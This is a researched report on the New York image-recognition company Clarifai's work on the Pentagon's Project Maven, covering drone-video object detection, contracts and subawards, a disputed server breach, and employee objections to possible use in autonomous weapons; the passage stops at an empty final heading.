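# Clarifai's computer-vision work for the Pentagon's Project Maven

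## What Project Maven asked Clarifai to build

Clarifai is a New York company that makes image-recognition software. In 2017 it began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to use artificial intelligence in military intelligence, starting with the analysis of drone video. Clarifai's work became public in June 2018, soon after Google, the best-known company on the programme, had said it would not renew its contract.

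Matt Zeiler founded Clarifai in 2013. Its early customers used the software to find inappropriate images on web forums or to sort items in online shops, according to Bloomberg's *How One AI Startup Decided to Embrace Military Work, Despite Controversy*. The company's technical reputation came from the 2013 ImageNet Challenge, an image-recognition contest, where Clarifai (2021) says it won the top five places in image classification.

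Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created Project Maven, formally called the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, on 26 April 2017 in the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He told the team to start with full-motion video, the military's term for continuous video from a drone or other aircraft, in support of the campaign against ISIS. The team would first provide software for "object detection, classification, and alerts". Object detection software marks where an object is in an image and names its type, such as a person or a vehicle.

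The Pentagon had far more video than its analysts could watch. Allen (2017) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a team of analysts working around the clock could get through only a fraction of one drone's data, and that nobody looked at most of the rest. Analysts spent much of their time counting cars, people or activities on a screen and typing the totals into a spreadsheet or a slide. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven day to day, hoped that software would let one analyst do two or three times as much work. He said in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* that the immediate focus was 38 classes of object.

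In June 2017, Clarifai proposed adapting its commercial technology to detect and count cars and people in drone images, which closely matched this need. The Pentagon brought the company onto Maven that summer. Clarifai worked as a subcontractor, paid by the main contractor, ECS Federal of Virginia, rather than directly by the government. It was one of several companies on the programme, according to Axios' *AI company working on DOD project reportedly breached* (2018), so a report about "Maven's algorithms" may not be about Clarifai's.

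It is less clear how much Clarifai had to adapt its technology for the job. In Clarifai's *Why We're Part of Project Maven* (2018), Zeiler wrote that the company was using the same widely available version of its technology that any developer could access. That may well be true of the underlying software, but Allen observed that fitting such algorithms to a particular use was "not just plug-and-play". The adaptation lay largely in new training data, because a model trained on shop photographs taken at eye level has learned little about how a truck looks from high above.

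### How object detection on video works

People first go through frames of archived video, draw a box around each object of interest and give it a class, such as "person" or "truck". Allen reported that Maven's labellers had marked more than 150,000 images by December 2017, and that the team hoped to reach a million by the end of January. Cukor said that government analysts and engineers cleaned up the data, a data-labelling company helped the Pentagon's workforce label it, and outside vendors competed to supply algorithms that would work on it. Clarifai was one of those vendors.

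The next step is to train a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. For each labelled frame, the network predicts which objects appear and where. The training procedure measures how far those predictions are from the human labels, adjusts the values slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this over the whole collection many times.

The trained model then processes video that was not used in training. In the simplest setup, it treats each frame as a separate picture. For each object it finds, it outputs a box, a class and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Developers or users set a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. The analyst sees the remaining boxes drawn over the video. In Maven's first version, a second program, a Navy and Marine Corps application called Minotaur, worked out the object's coordinates and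 showed it on a map, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017).

Engineers judge a detector by two measures. Precision is the share of its boxes that are right: correct detections divided by all detections. Recall is the share of the real objects that it finds: correct detections divided by all the objects actually present. The threshold trades one against the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of frames contains 100 trucks:

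| Threshold | Boxes shown | Correct | False alarms | Trucks missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 180 | 95 | 85 | 5 | 53% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 110 | 85 | 25 | 15 | 77% | 85% |
| 0.8 | 64 | 60 | 4 | 40 | 94% | 60% |

Raising the threshold eliminates nearly all the false alarms but leaves 35 more trucks undetected. The right setting depends on the task. An analyst searching hours of empty desert footage for one vehicle may tolerate false alarms that an analyst watching a crowded market might find unbearable.

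In video, missed detections make the box around an object flicker. A hypothetical detector that finds a particular truck in 90% of frames would miss it in about three frames every second at 30 frames a second. If the misses were random, the box would stay on screen for a full second only about 4% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times). This hardly matters for counting trucks, since the software detects the truck many times, but it is very irritating for a person watching the screen. A higher threshold makes the flicker worse because more frames fall below it. The usual remedy is to add tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next and keeps the box on screen across short gaps.

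### The first trials

Maven's first users ran into both problems. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a history of the programme in 2026, described its early deployment in Somalia to Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The Maven team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset few people, and partly because someone on the team knew a commander there. The algorithms worked poorly with older military computer systems. They were "picking up everything", and because they assessed each frame separately, the detections flickered on and off. The analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software. Kraus (2026), reviewing Manson's book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, adds that the special operators disconnected it altogether.

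Changing the threshold could not have fixed both complaints, because a lower one would have steadied the boxes but added to the clutter, and a higher one would have done the reverse. The team sent someone who understood the work of watching drone feeds. This person sat with the analysts, coaxed them into trying again and helped to tune how they used the software. The form of the marker also mattered, since a solid blob could cover a possible weapon on a man's shoulder, while an open box would leave it visible. Later, during a live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Manson treats this as the point at which sceptical supporters began to change their minds, though she also calls the software "extremely shonky for years after that".

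Accounts from the time were much more positive. In December 2017, Allen reported strong praise from military users. Government Executive, drawing on Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, the programme's director, reported that the software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time a few days into its first trial, and about 80% after just over a week and six refinements to the algorithm. Kraus, by contrast, citing Manson's book, reports that more than half of the detections were still wrong after the operators had begun to find them useful.

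The figures may not contradict each other. A detector that finds 80 of 100 objects and also draws 100 false boxes has a recall of 80% and a precision of 44%, and "correct 80% of the time" could refer to recall. Shanahan's figure came without a definition, so it is hard to interpret. The accounts also disagree about where the trial took place. Government Executive put it at an undisclosed location in the Middle East, but Shanahan said the terrain had more scrub and fewer buildings than the Middle Eastern video used in training, which would fit Somalia. Both accounts also concern a first deployment at the end of 2017, so they may well describe the same trial.

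None of these accounts identifies the company whose algorithms ran in Somalia, so there is no good basis for crediting or blaming Clarifai. No one appears to have published an accuracy figure for Clarifai's Maven models, and there is none in Zeiler's 2018 statement or Bloomberg's profile of the company. A single figure would have been of little use to outsiders without the conditions in which it was measured. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle rather than dusty yellow ground.

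### Triage or targeting

The software in the Somalia trial drew boxes for an analyst, who could ignore them or, as happened in the trial, switch them off. It was not an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Officials and companies stressed this difference when they spoke about Maven in public. Breaking Defense (2017) described the programme as a way to sort surveillance video and said it was "not SkyNet", the computer that attacks humanity in the Terminator films. Cukor said in 2017 that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". eWeek's *Google Putting AI Technology to Work Evaluating Military Drone Images* (2018) quotes a Google spokesman as saying that Google's part "flags images for human review".

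Manson writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that Cukor and his supporters never meant to stop at surveillance and wanted from the outset to use AI to help target people and objects. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she describes Cukor's early idea of a digital map with a white dot that a user could click to take a coordinate and target it. Work told her that he had always seen AI as a pursuit of autonomy, both in systems that match targets with weapons and in machines that move across the front line by themselves.

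This is strong evidence about the leaders' aims, since it rests on long interviews with the two men who conceived and authorised the programme. But they gave those interviews after targeting had become Maven's best-known use, and hindsight may have made the plan seem firmer than it was. The founding memo is consistent with either reading, since it refers both to easing the burden on analysts and to "actionable intelligence" for a campaign in which the United States was bombing ISIS. Manson's finding also concerns the Pentagon, and does not establish what Clarifai's managers knew in June 2017, when they offered to count cars and people. Zeiler's stated purpose a year later was to save the lives of soldiers and civilians.

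A detector that finds a truck for an analyst can help bring about a strike on the truck while a human commander remains responsible for ordering it. An autonomous weapon would need the same kind of detector. Manson reports that Maven algorithms now run on autonomous drone boats, though nothing in her account ties Clarifai's models to them. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as Manson told Hendrix, and does not promise a human in the loop. That wording could mean supervision of a process rather than a decision at each step.

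### The Maven Smart System

The targeting map that Cukor wanted became the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines intelligence feeds and helps develop targets. The data company Palantir built it after taking on the work when Google left. The clearest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from CSIS, a Washington research institute. Computer-vision models find possible targets in live drone or satellite video and mark them with yellow boxes, much as in 2017. The user can now select a marked target, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result, all on one screen. Language models help with analysis and planning.

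The platform falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because a person still gives the order, but that person may give it little thought. In the workflow Manson studied in 2023 and 2024, people had been involved at six points in the decision cycle. Computers were taking over at three of them, and at one the human role was becoming supervisory. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

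The system's use grew quickly in 2026 with the American war against Iran. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and more than 100,000 by September. Another official said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Both men were promoting the system, and the number of targets struck does not show how many the AI found or how many were the right targets. Still, the growth itself is not in doubt. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

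No known source places Clarifai's models on the Maven Smart System, and the company does not appear in CSIS's description of the system, Kraus's review or Manson's published excerpt. The nearest link is Clarifai's work with Palantir on TITAN, a separate Army project to build a ground station that would combine data from space, aerial and ground sensors. In April 2021 Clarifai announced that it was supplying object detection models on Palantir's data platform for the project's first phase. Clarifai may still have contributed to the Maven Smart System, because according to Manson more than fifty companies' work feeds into it, and the public accounts name few of them.

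## The contracts and the money

The only known figure for the value of Clarifai's first Maven contract comes from Amy Liu, an employee on the project who filed a complaint about the company's security. She put it at $7 million for six months, Bloomberg reported in 2018. Clarifai declined to comment on the contract's size, and Liu said a settlement barred her from giving interviews. She may well have known the terms, but no public document appears to confirm her figure.

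Six months of Maven would have brought Clarifai $7 million, more than a sixth of the $40 million it had raised from investors in its first five years. Three people familiar with the project told Bloomberg that the deal was significantly larger than any of Clarifai's commercial deals. Most of those were small, a few customers supplied most of the revenue, and a person with knowledge of the finances described sales in 2017 as slow. One former employee called Maven a lifeline. Zeiler disputed this, saying that the company had no cash-flow problems and had recently had some profitable months. Both descriptions could be fair, since a company can have cash and still badly need a large customer.

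About ten people worked on the project. Liu's figure works out to $700,000 per person for half a year, far more than salaries would explain, so the price presumably also covered computing, software licences and a profit. In his June 2018 post for Clarifai, Zeiler referred to "the initial contract", which suggests that he expected or already had another, but he gave no terms for either.

Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon allocated $16 million to Maven in fiscal 2018 and $13.9 million in fiscal 2019, but these figures are a poor basis for working out Clarifai's share. Its contract would be 44% of the 2018 figure, which is hard to believe of one subcontractor among several on a programme that also had to pay ECS Federal and a data-labelling company. Bloomberg did not explain whether its figures covered all of Maven's spending or only one budget line. Clarifai also joined in the summer of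 2017, before fiscal 2018 began on 1 October, so some of its money may have come from the previous year's budget.

### Neural Net One

Later in 2018 Clarifai announced Neural Net One, a Washington subsidiary that would handle only government work. It planned to seek defence and intelligence contracts, along with work in disaster relief, border security and environmental monitoring. Sean Alger, who had experience selling software to the government, ran the office. Its staff of 11 made up just over 10% of Clarifai's workforce, according to Bloomberg.

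Zeiler said Maven had been a trial run for further Pentagon work from the start, and he thought Clarifai's government sales could outpace its commercial ones. He was launching a government business at the time, so it suited him to describe Maven as part of a plan. But the timing gives his account some support, because Clarifai hired Alger in May 2018, a month before Liu made the company's role public. The subsidiary was therefore not simply a response to the publicity. There was also a market to pursue. An analyst at Bloomberg Government counted more than two dozen open federal solicitations that listed computer vision or image processing among their requirements, most of them from the Defense Department.

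Zeiler cited staffing issues as another reason for having an autonomous subsidiary. Neither he nor Alger would predict how much of Clarifai's business would eventually come from the government. Alger spoke at length about finding disaster survivors and missing children but was vague about military uses, saying only that the company had products for detecting objects in aerial and satellite images.

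### Poulson's search of the spending records

The best evidence of what followed the tryout is *Easy as PAI* (Poulson, 2021), a study for Tech Inquiry, which tracks companies' dealings with governments. Jack Poulson had previously studied only prime awards, the contracts an agency signs directly with a company. A search of those would miss Clarifai's Maven work because Clarifai was a subcontractor to ECS Federal. For the 2021 study he added subawards, the payments from main contractors to subcontractors that are listed on the government site USASpending.gov. Each entry gives a recipient, an amount, a date and usually a short description of the work.

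Poulson found three ECS contracts, code-named Kubera, Pavement and Avalanche, and linked each to Maven through the descriptions of its subawards, because the main contracts were not clearly labelled as Maven's. One subaward under Pavement, for example, was to support "Project Maven's High Altitude and Captured Enemy Material" work. The link for Avalanche is weaker. It rests on a subaward to Prescient Edge for an attempt to integrate Maven with Minotaur, the mapping application from Maven's first version.

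The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) has since confirmed the links to Maven that matter most for Clarifai. It lists the Maven awards made between September 2018 and February 2020, including the ECS contracts Kubera and Pavement and a third ECS contract, Bronze, that Poulson had not covered. Avalanche is missing because it began later, as Poulson (2022) pointed out in *Data Fusion, “Publicly Available Information”, and Project Maven*. He named Clarifai as a subcontractor on Kubera and Pavement but not on Avalanche, so Avalanche's weaker link to Maven does not affect Clarifai's total.

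| ECS contract | Period | Subawards that mention Maven | On the Inspector General's list | Clarifai among the subcontractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kubera | September 2018 to August 2022 | Rebellion Defense, GATR | Yes | Yes |
| Pavement | February 2020 to February 2023 | Technical Intelligence Solutions, an SAP subsidiary | Yes | Yes |
| Avalanche | April 2020 to March 2023 | Prescient Edge | No, began later | Not named |
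| Bronze | Awarded between September 2018 and February 2020 | Not studied by Poulson | Yes | Unknown |

Poulson counted $25.2 million in subawards to Clarifai and Neural Net One between August 2019 and March 2021. Only Microsoft's total was larger, at $31.6 million. Palantir came third with $24.2 million, all for software licences, and Amazon's cloud business fourth with $19.2 million. Subawards to the 33 AI and analytics subcontractors he listed totalled about $198 million, of which Clarifai's share was roughly an eighth. These sums are obligations, or money committed, and can differ from what the companies finally receive.

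Subawards of $198 million in about two and a half years are far out of proportion to a budget of $13.9 million for fiscal 2019. Either Maven grew very quickly or Bloomberg's numbers covered only part of it, and both may be true. Liu's figure of $7 million for six months no longer looks strange. Spread evenly over the 20 months, $25.2 million comes to nearly $1.3 million a month, close to the $1.2 million a month that her account implies for 2017. This does not confirm her account, and the dates of subawards need not match the dates of the work.

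### What the money was for

The descriptions show Clarifai doing considerably more than counting cars and people in drone images:

- **Drone video.** Clarifai worked on the third "sprint" of Maven's full-motion video effort, including deployment to classified networks. A sprint on Maven was a 90-day round of development, according to the DoD Inspector General.
- **Satellite images.** The company applied machine learning to multispectral still images, which record several bands of light, including some that people cannot see. This work covered both classified networks and an unclassified Army one.
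- **Facial recognition.** The entry reads "Development of Facial Recognition". Poulson later placed this work under Kubera.
- **A filter for captured and public material.** Clarifai built an "NSFW filter", the usual term for software that picks out pornographic or otherwise offensive images, for captured enemy material and publicly available information.

The filter was close to Clarifai's original business of finding inappropriate images on web forums. Facial recognition was a bigger step from detecting people, because it is normally used to identify them. The description does not specify whose faces the software was for or where the pictures came from. Photographs on a captured phone would be easier to analyze than video shot from high above, but that is a guess.

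Poulson concluded that a single Maven subcontractor was using facial recognition to analyse satellite images, drone footage and publicly available information. The first part, that one subcontractor was analysing all three sources, is a reasonable summary of the entries, but they mention the development of facial recognition without connecting it to any of those sources. Neither Clarifai nor ECS responded when he asked about the scope of Clarifai's work.

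It is also difficult to tell how much any one company's models mattered, because the Pentagon was evidently paying several companies for similar work. Microsoft had a $12.4 million subaward for the same third sprint on drone video, and Amazon had one for detecting and classifying objects in such video. The phrase "deployment to the classified domains" means only that Clarifai was to get its software running on classified networks. It is not evidence that analysts used the software or that it worked well.

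### Gaps in the records

The records do not include the contract that made Clarifai known. Kubera, the earliest of the three, began in September 2018, more than a year after Clarifai joined Maven, and the first Clarifai subaward dates from August 2019. If Liu's figure is right, Clarifai's Maven contracts were worth at least $32 million by March 2021. The total could be higher because Poulson's data do not cover the period between the end of the first contract and September 2018, any work under Bronze, or anything ECS reported after he published, when Kubera and Pavement had not yet ended.

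A company's absence from the list of subawards is weak evidence that it did no work on Maven. Google does not appear there, although the Pentagon had confirmed that it was an ECS subcontractor on the project. Poulson suggested that Google's subaward was undisclosed or that the money passed through Carahsoft, a company that resells other firms' technology to the government. A simpler explanation may be that Google joined Maven before these contracts began, so its original subcontract, like Clarifai's, could belong to an earlier contract.

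About three years after the 2021 study, Poulson reported in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that the government had deleted the public entries for the $142 million Pavement contract and a related $52.25 million ECS contract. The second contract covered the collection of public and commercially available data on the Army's unclassified network. A defence official cited two provisions of the federal purchasing rules. One allows agencies to withhold several kinds of contract information, including any that is classified or would compromise national security. The other exempts agencies that the purchasing rules do not cover, such as the CIA. The official's office would not identify the exempt agency or confirm that national security was the reason.

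The deletion makes the entries harder to check, but it gives no reason to think they were wrong. Tech Inquiry kept a copy of the Pavement record, so anyone verifying Clarifai's part in that contract now has to rely largely on the organisation that first reported it. The Inspector General's list still independently confirms that Pavement was a Maven contract, but not the payments to Clarifai.

### How the Pentagon monitored the contracts

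The Inspector General found that the Army and the Maven team had monitored the contracts according to the rules, but did not assess whether Maven worked. Officials met the contractors every week to discuss technical progress and planned spending, reviewed the financial reports in detail, and regularly inspected how the algorithms performed in each round of testing and fielding. The head of the Maven team served as technical monitor for all the contracts, a role that included checking that contractors delivered what they had promised.

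The DoD Inspector General's main criticism was that the team had not written down its methods, and it warned that oversight could lapse as the programme grew and staff moved on. The team then produced a standard operating procedure and a guide to Maven's purchasing, and the Inspector General closed the related recommendation.

The review is decent evidence that the government supervised ECS. It is much less useful for judging Clarifai, because it covered the government's management of its direct contractors, and the public version contains no accuracy figures or assessment of a subcontractor's models. The investigators relied on documents and remote interviews with the bodies under review because the pandemic ruled out visits. The Inspector General had also evaluated Maven itself in November 2019, but that report is classified. Tech Inquiry requested it in January 2022, and in March Poulson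 said agencies were reviewing it for possible release.

### Clarifai's defence work since Maven

In April 2025, eight years after it joined Maven, Clarifai (2025) announced a contract for similar work with the Air Force Research Laboratory. The aim was to identify and label objects in full-motion video automatically, to reduce analysts' workload. Clarifai did not disclose the contract's value.

In March 2026 the same laboratory gave Clarifai another award, an order worth up to $1,249,676 over 21 months for AI to help analyse imagery, according to HigherGov's *FA864926P0013*, an entry in a database of federal contracts. The money came from a research programme for small businesses, and HigherGov estimates that it would support about three full-time staff. The order comes to at most about $60,000 a month, roughly a twentieth of the monthly rate that Liu described for 2017.

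Two months later, in May 2026, Nebius, a Dutch company that provides computing infrastructure for AI, hired Clarifai's founder, Zeiler, and its core engineering team. It also licensed Clarifai's technology for running AI models efficiently. SiliconANGLE's *Nebius snaps up Clarifai’s compute orchestration tech and talent* (2026) reports that Nebius took over Clarifai's patents as well. *Nebius to License AI Technology, Welcome Core Team From Clarifai* (2026), by Nebius's law firm Paul, Weiss, mentions only a licence and the hiring. Neither says that Nebius bought Clarifai itself.

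The defence business seems to have stayed with Clarifai. BriefGlance's *Nebius Acquires Clarifai Team and Licenses IP to Bolster AI Inference Platform*, a short summary of the deal, states that the licence excludes Clarifai's older computer-vision models and its defence-related intellectual property. Clarifai's page *The Enterprise AI Platform* announced the deal and continued to advertise the company's platform. The Air Force order nominally runs until about the end of 2027. As of late 2026, it is unclear who owns and runs what remains of Clarifai, or who is working on that order now that the core engineers have left.

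## What employees were told and how they responded

A few years before 2018, well before Maven, Clarifai's staff discussed two kinds of controversial customer, the military and the pornography industry. Several pornography companies wanted software to classify videos by the acts in each scene. Three people who knew of the conversation told Bloomberg that Clarifai decided to avoid both kinds of customer. Zeiler acknowledged that such discussions took place but said he had never ruled out working with the military. Some employees later resented that Clarifai had taken on Maven without reopening the question.

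### What staff knew about Maven

When Clarifai joined Maven in the summer of 2017, Zeiler offered financial incentives to the project's staff and told them that they might need to work over holidays. They worked apart from everyone else, at first in a windowless room with its glass doors covered, according to KQED's *When Technology Can Be Used to Build Weapons*, an NPR story from 2019. Liz O'Sullivan joined Clarifai in early 2017, and her team collected and labelled training data. She told Angwin (2021) of the news site The Markup that she remembered surveillance cameras in the ceiling, "spyware" on the project's laptops, and colleagues who no longer came to lunch.

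Zeiler told NPR that the contract required secrecy, which would explain why the rest of the company was kept out. More seriously, three former employees told Bloomberg that Zeiler did not at first fully explain the project even to those working on it, which they said was unique among Clarifai's contracts. A person who had worked directly on it told NPR that many in the room were not entirely clear what the technology was for. Zeiler denies this. "We got briefed before even writing a single line of code," he said in the KQED story, adding that he had briefed everyone he asked to take part.

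The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. In his June 2018 post for Clarifai, Zeiler wrote that every member of the team knew "the nature of the work". That could describe an engineer who had heard that the job was to detect vehicles in aerial images for a government customer, but who might not have known who would use the detections or why. Former employees also told NPR that information trickled out over the following months, and that the project's staff then received an email with some details and a brief reference to "Project Maven". This fits an incomplete first briefing better than a full one. But the KQED story doesn't date the email, which may only have put in writing what some people already knew.

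Accounts differ less on what employees outside the project were told. According to Zeiler, Clarifai described the project to the wider company as "a government initiative" once it had finalised the first contract, and every employee had signed a non-disclosure agreement. O'Sullivan told Angwin that people outside the project knew only that it was a lucrative government contract. Eventually they learned its name and found its website, which showed that the work involved drone photography and the Middle East. Staff then talked openly about the risks. They found military assurances that humans would always control armed machines, but also papers from military organisations about experiments with arming robots.

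The public learned of Clarifai's role on 12 June 2018, when the technology magazine WIRED reported it. Zeiler declined to confirm to WIRED that the company was involved, then published his defence of the work the next day.

### The server incident

WIRED's story was mainly about a security breach and centered on Amy Liu, whom SC Magazine describes as an Air Force captain. Liu, the source of the $7 million figure for the first contract, sued Clarifai, alleging that it had fired her for insisting that it report the breach to the Pentagon. She also filed a complaint with the Department of Defense.

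Liu's lawsuit alleged that Clarifai discovered the intrusion on or about 7 November 2017, according to a redacted copy she shared for Infosecurity Magazine's *Clarifai Tries to Clear Up News of Compromised Server*. Axios reported that WIRED also saw an incident report and spoke to two people about when the Pentagon heard of the intrusion. Clarifai gave its account in a post by Zeiler and through a company spokesperson.

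| Question | Liu and WIRED's sources | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|
| Who got in? | A person or group in Russia, or one using a Russian internet address | An "untargeted bot" |
| What was at risk? | Possibly all of Clarifai's code and much of its customer data | The bot reached no data, algorithms or code |
| When did Clarifai tell the Pentagon? | Not for at least several weeks | After a full assessment, on a date it did not give |
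| Why did Liu lose her job? | She pressed the company to report the breach | Lawful, legitimate business reasons |

Many of these claims are compatible. An early incident report describes what an intruder could have reached, and a later investigation may well find that the intruder reached much less. A Russian internet address does not identify an attacker, since an automated program scanning for weak servers could easily use one. In its summary of the lawsuit, SC Magazine wrote that "Russian operatives" hacked the company, which goes further than Liu's own wording.

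Zeiler's strongest evidence is that, by his account, an independent security firm confirmed the bot had accessed nothing. But Clarifai does not appear to have published the firm's report. Liu also alleged that someone at Clarifai "accidentally" (her quotation marks) deleted a binary file from the server during the company's investigation, destroying some evidence of the breach. If she is right, the firm may have had less to examine than Zeiler's summary suggests.

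The two sides also nearly agree about the delay. Zeiler wrote that Clarifai notified its customers after completing an assessment that included an outside audit, which could easily have taken several weeks. ClearanceJobs (2018), a site for people with security clearances, pointed to a federal rule that requires defence contractors to "rapidly report" cyber incidents that affect systems holding protected defence information, the information itself, or a contractor's ability to provide critical operational support. Zeiler said the server was an isolated research machine and that government customers did not use Clarifai's infrastructure. If so, the rule may not have applied. But he wrote in the same post that Maven used the same version of Clarifai's software as everyone else, so a theft of the company's general code would have exposed software used on Maven even if the server held no military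 data.

No court appears to have ruled on any of this before the settlement that Liu mentioned to Bloomberg, so three claims were left publicly untested: that the bot took nothing, that Clarifai was obliged to report the hack to the Pentagon sooner, and that it dismissed Liu for demanding a report. According to the lawsuit, Clarifai had offered her a choice between immediate dismissal and resignation with six weeks' pay, on condition that she sign an agreement not to disclose the hack. A confidentiality clause covering an unreported breach of a defence contractor would be much harder to defend than the clauses common in separation agreements.

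Liu's known complaint was about security and Clarifai's lack of openness with the Pentagon. In the quoted parts of her lawsuit, she does not object to working for the Pentagon. Her case is therefore poor evidence that staff opposed Maven on moral grounds, although it made the project public.

### How many people objected

In his post, Zeiler argued that saving the lives of soldiers and civilians fitted the company's mission, and that the same capabilities could help with disaster response and search and rescue. He also encouraged employees to express their thoughts openly. He wrote that two people had decided they no longer wanted to work on Maven and that Clarifai had moved them to other projects. He later told Bloomberg that one of them had cited a personal objection to working with the government.

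Bloomberg reported that at least two employees left the company because they feared that military work would crowd out everything else. "If you're a Palantir, and that's the company culture, that's fine," one of them said, but Clarifai's culture had been "kind of the opposite". Those who left may include one or both of the people who had transferred off Maven. Together with O'Sullivan, who resigned in January 2019, the two groups total at least three people and perhaps five or more. That is a small part of a workforce of roughly a hundred, but the two transfers alone were a fifth of the Maven team of about ten. Clarifai also lost its vice presidents of product, engineering and research around this time, but Bloomberg did not link those departures to Maven.

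Employees who objected to Maven told Bloomberg that it was hard to say how many colleagues agreed with them. NPR's sources said many employees were comfortable with Maven, while others resented the secrecy and some found the work morally troubling. Four former employees told Bloomberg that Zeiler's lack of candour had damaged morale, made recruitment harder and undermined trust. This complaint seems to have been more widespread than the objection to military work, since someone could approve of Maven and still dislike learning about it late.

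Nearly all the critical accounts come from people who had left or who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. These people may have been unhappier than most employees, and they could speak only for themselves and the people they knew. Their accounts agree about the secrecy, and Zeiler's statements confirm much of it. Employees who were content with Maven appear in the coverage almost only through what managers said about them.

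Zeiler and Sean Alger, who ran the new government subsidiary, told Bloomberg that employees had become less uneasy about the project as they learned more about it. Alger cited a favourable staff poll but gave no figures, and Clarifai does not appear to have published it. The poll is very weak evidence without its wording, the number of replies and some assurance that they were anonymous. Opinion inside a company can also improve because critics leave.

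Zeiler also told Bloomberg that Clarifai had spent several months developing an ethics department. In the Nobel Women's Initiative's *I was ready to risk it all*, O'Sullivan said she had been nominated to work with the board on ethics oversight. She tried to limit whom Clarifai would sell facial recognition to and which defence projects it would accept, and she wanted to rule out autonomous weapons, but she concluded that this was impossible. Neither she nor Zeiler said in these interviews whether the department had staff or the power to stop a project, and her experience suggests that any power it had was weak.

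### O'Sullivan's letter

On the night of 16 January 2019, O'Sullivan sent Zeiler and the whole staff a letter she had been working on for weeks. *At Amazon, Google, and More, Big Tech Employees Are Speaking Out* (Maldonado, 2019) reports that she wrote the three-page letter on behalf of a group of employees. Its main question was whether Clarifai's technology would be used to build weapons. KQED quotes several of its other questions, including "Are you going to vet how it's used?" and "Do we care if this is used to hurt people?" In a passage quoted by UNC Alumni, her university's alumni publication, she asked whether any private company could know if the military would combine its aerial object recognition with drones that kill without human approval.

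The letter also asked Zeiler to commit to a series of ethical measures and to sign a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. O'Sullivan's article for the American Civil Liberties Union, *I Quit My Job to Protest My Company’s Work* (2019), dates this pledge to 2014 and credits it to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, which is almost certainly a mistake. She told Angwin that the pledge came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, which announced one on 18 July 2018. Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, lists Musk among the signatories, but Hawking had died that March. O'Sullivan probably confused the pledge with an open letter of July 2015, signed by both men, that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The 2018 pledge committed its signatories, including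 more than 160 companies and organisations, not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

Clarifai could perhaps have signed the pledge and stayed on Maven. Conn explains that the institute's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon excludes today's drones, which are under human control. A company that only helped analysts watch drone video could therefore have argued that it was complying. The promise not to "support" autonomous weapons would have been harder to keep, since Clarifai could not easily control what the Pentagon later did with its models.

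Zeiler answered the letter at a staff meeting about a week later, and O'Sullivan resigned the next day. She told NPR that he said the technology was likely to end up in weapons, "and autonomous weapons at that". In her ACLU article, she wrote that he was "totally willing to sell autonomous weapons technology to our government". The second claim is stronger because it describes a willingness to sell rather than a prediction. Zeiler did not deny the prediction. He told NPR that Clarifai would not build missiles, but that he thought its technology "will make its way into autonomous weapons" through its partnerships with the Pentagon and other contractors. The core of O'Sullivan's account is therefore unusually well supported for one by a departing employee, despite the problems with her dates.

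### Whether workers can know how their technology will be used

O'Sullivan argued that the same object-detection software can serve civilian purposes or guide a weapon. She wrote for the ACLU that a technology worker had no way to tell whether Maven was only about "counting things" or was a targeting system for autonomous drones. She told UNC Alumni that a drone that chose and destroyed its own targets would need this kind of software, and that no regulation prevented the military from using it that way.

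Clarifai's conduct supports the argument. By several accounts, people on the project did not clearly understand how it was being used at the time, so they could hardly have predicted later uses. Katrina Manson's later interviews with the Pentagon's leaders showed that they had wanted to do more than count cars and people. Zeiler, who knew far more about the contract than O'Sullivan did, expected the outcome she feared.

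The argument is weaker as a guide to what a worker should do. Almost any good object detector could help a weapon find a target, including one sold to online shops. If Maven used the version of Clarifai's software that any developer could buy, refusing the contract would not have stopped the Pentagon from getting it. O'Sullivan responded to this problem by judging companies by their customer, writing that she would not work for any company that took part in Maven or otherwise contributed dual-use research to the Pentagon. That rule is workable, but it also excludes harmless military projects, such as software for finding earthquake survivors.

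She wrote that official policy required a human in the loop for every decision to kill, with a loophole. The policy has no such requirement, which makes her worry more reasonable. She also cited the Israeli Harop drone as an autonomous weapon already in use, but it finds its targets by their radar signals, so it does not show that image recognition was ready for the same job. A drone that searched for particular people or vehicles by sight would need software much more like Clarifai's.

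O'Sullivan first asked Zeiler to tell staff who the customers were and to check how they used the product, which would have reduced the uncertainty. She resigned after he told her what he expected to happen, so uncertainty was not her only reason for leaving.

### Accuracy and China

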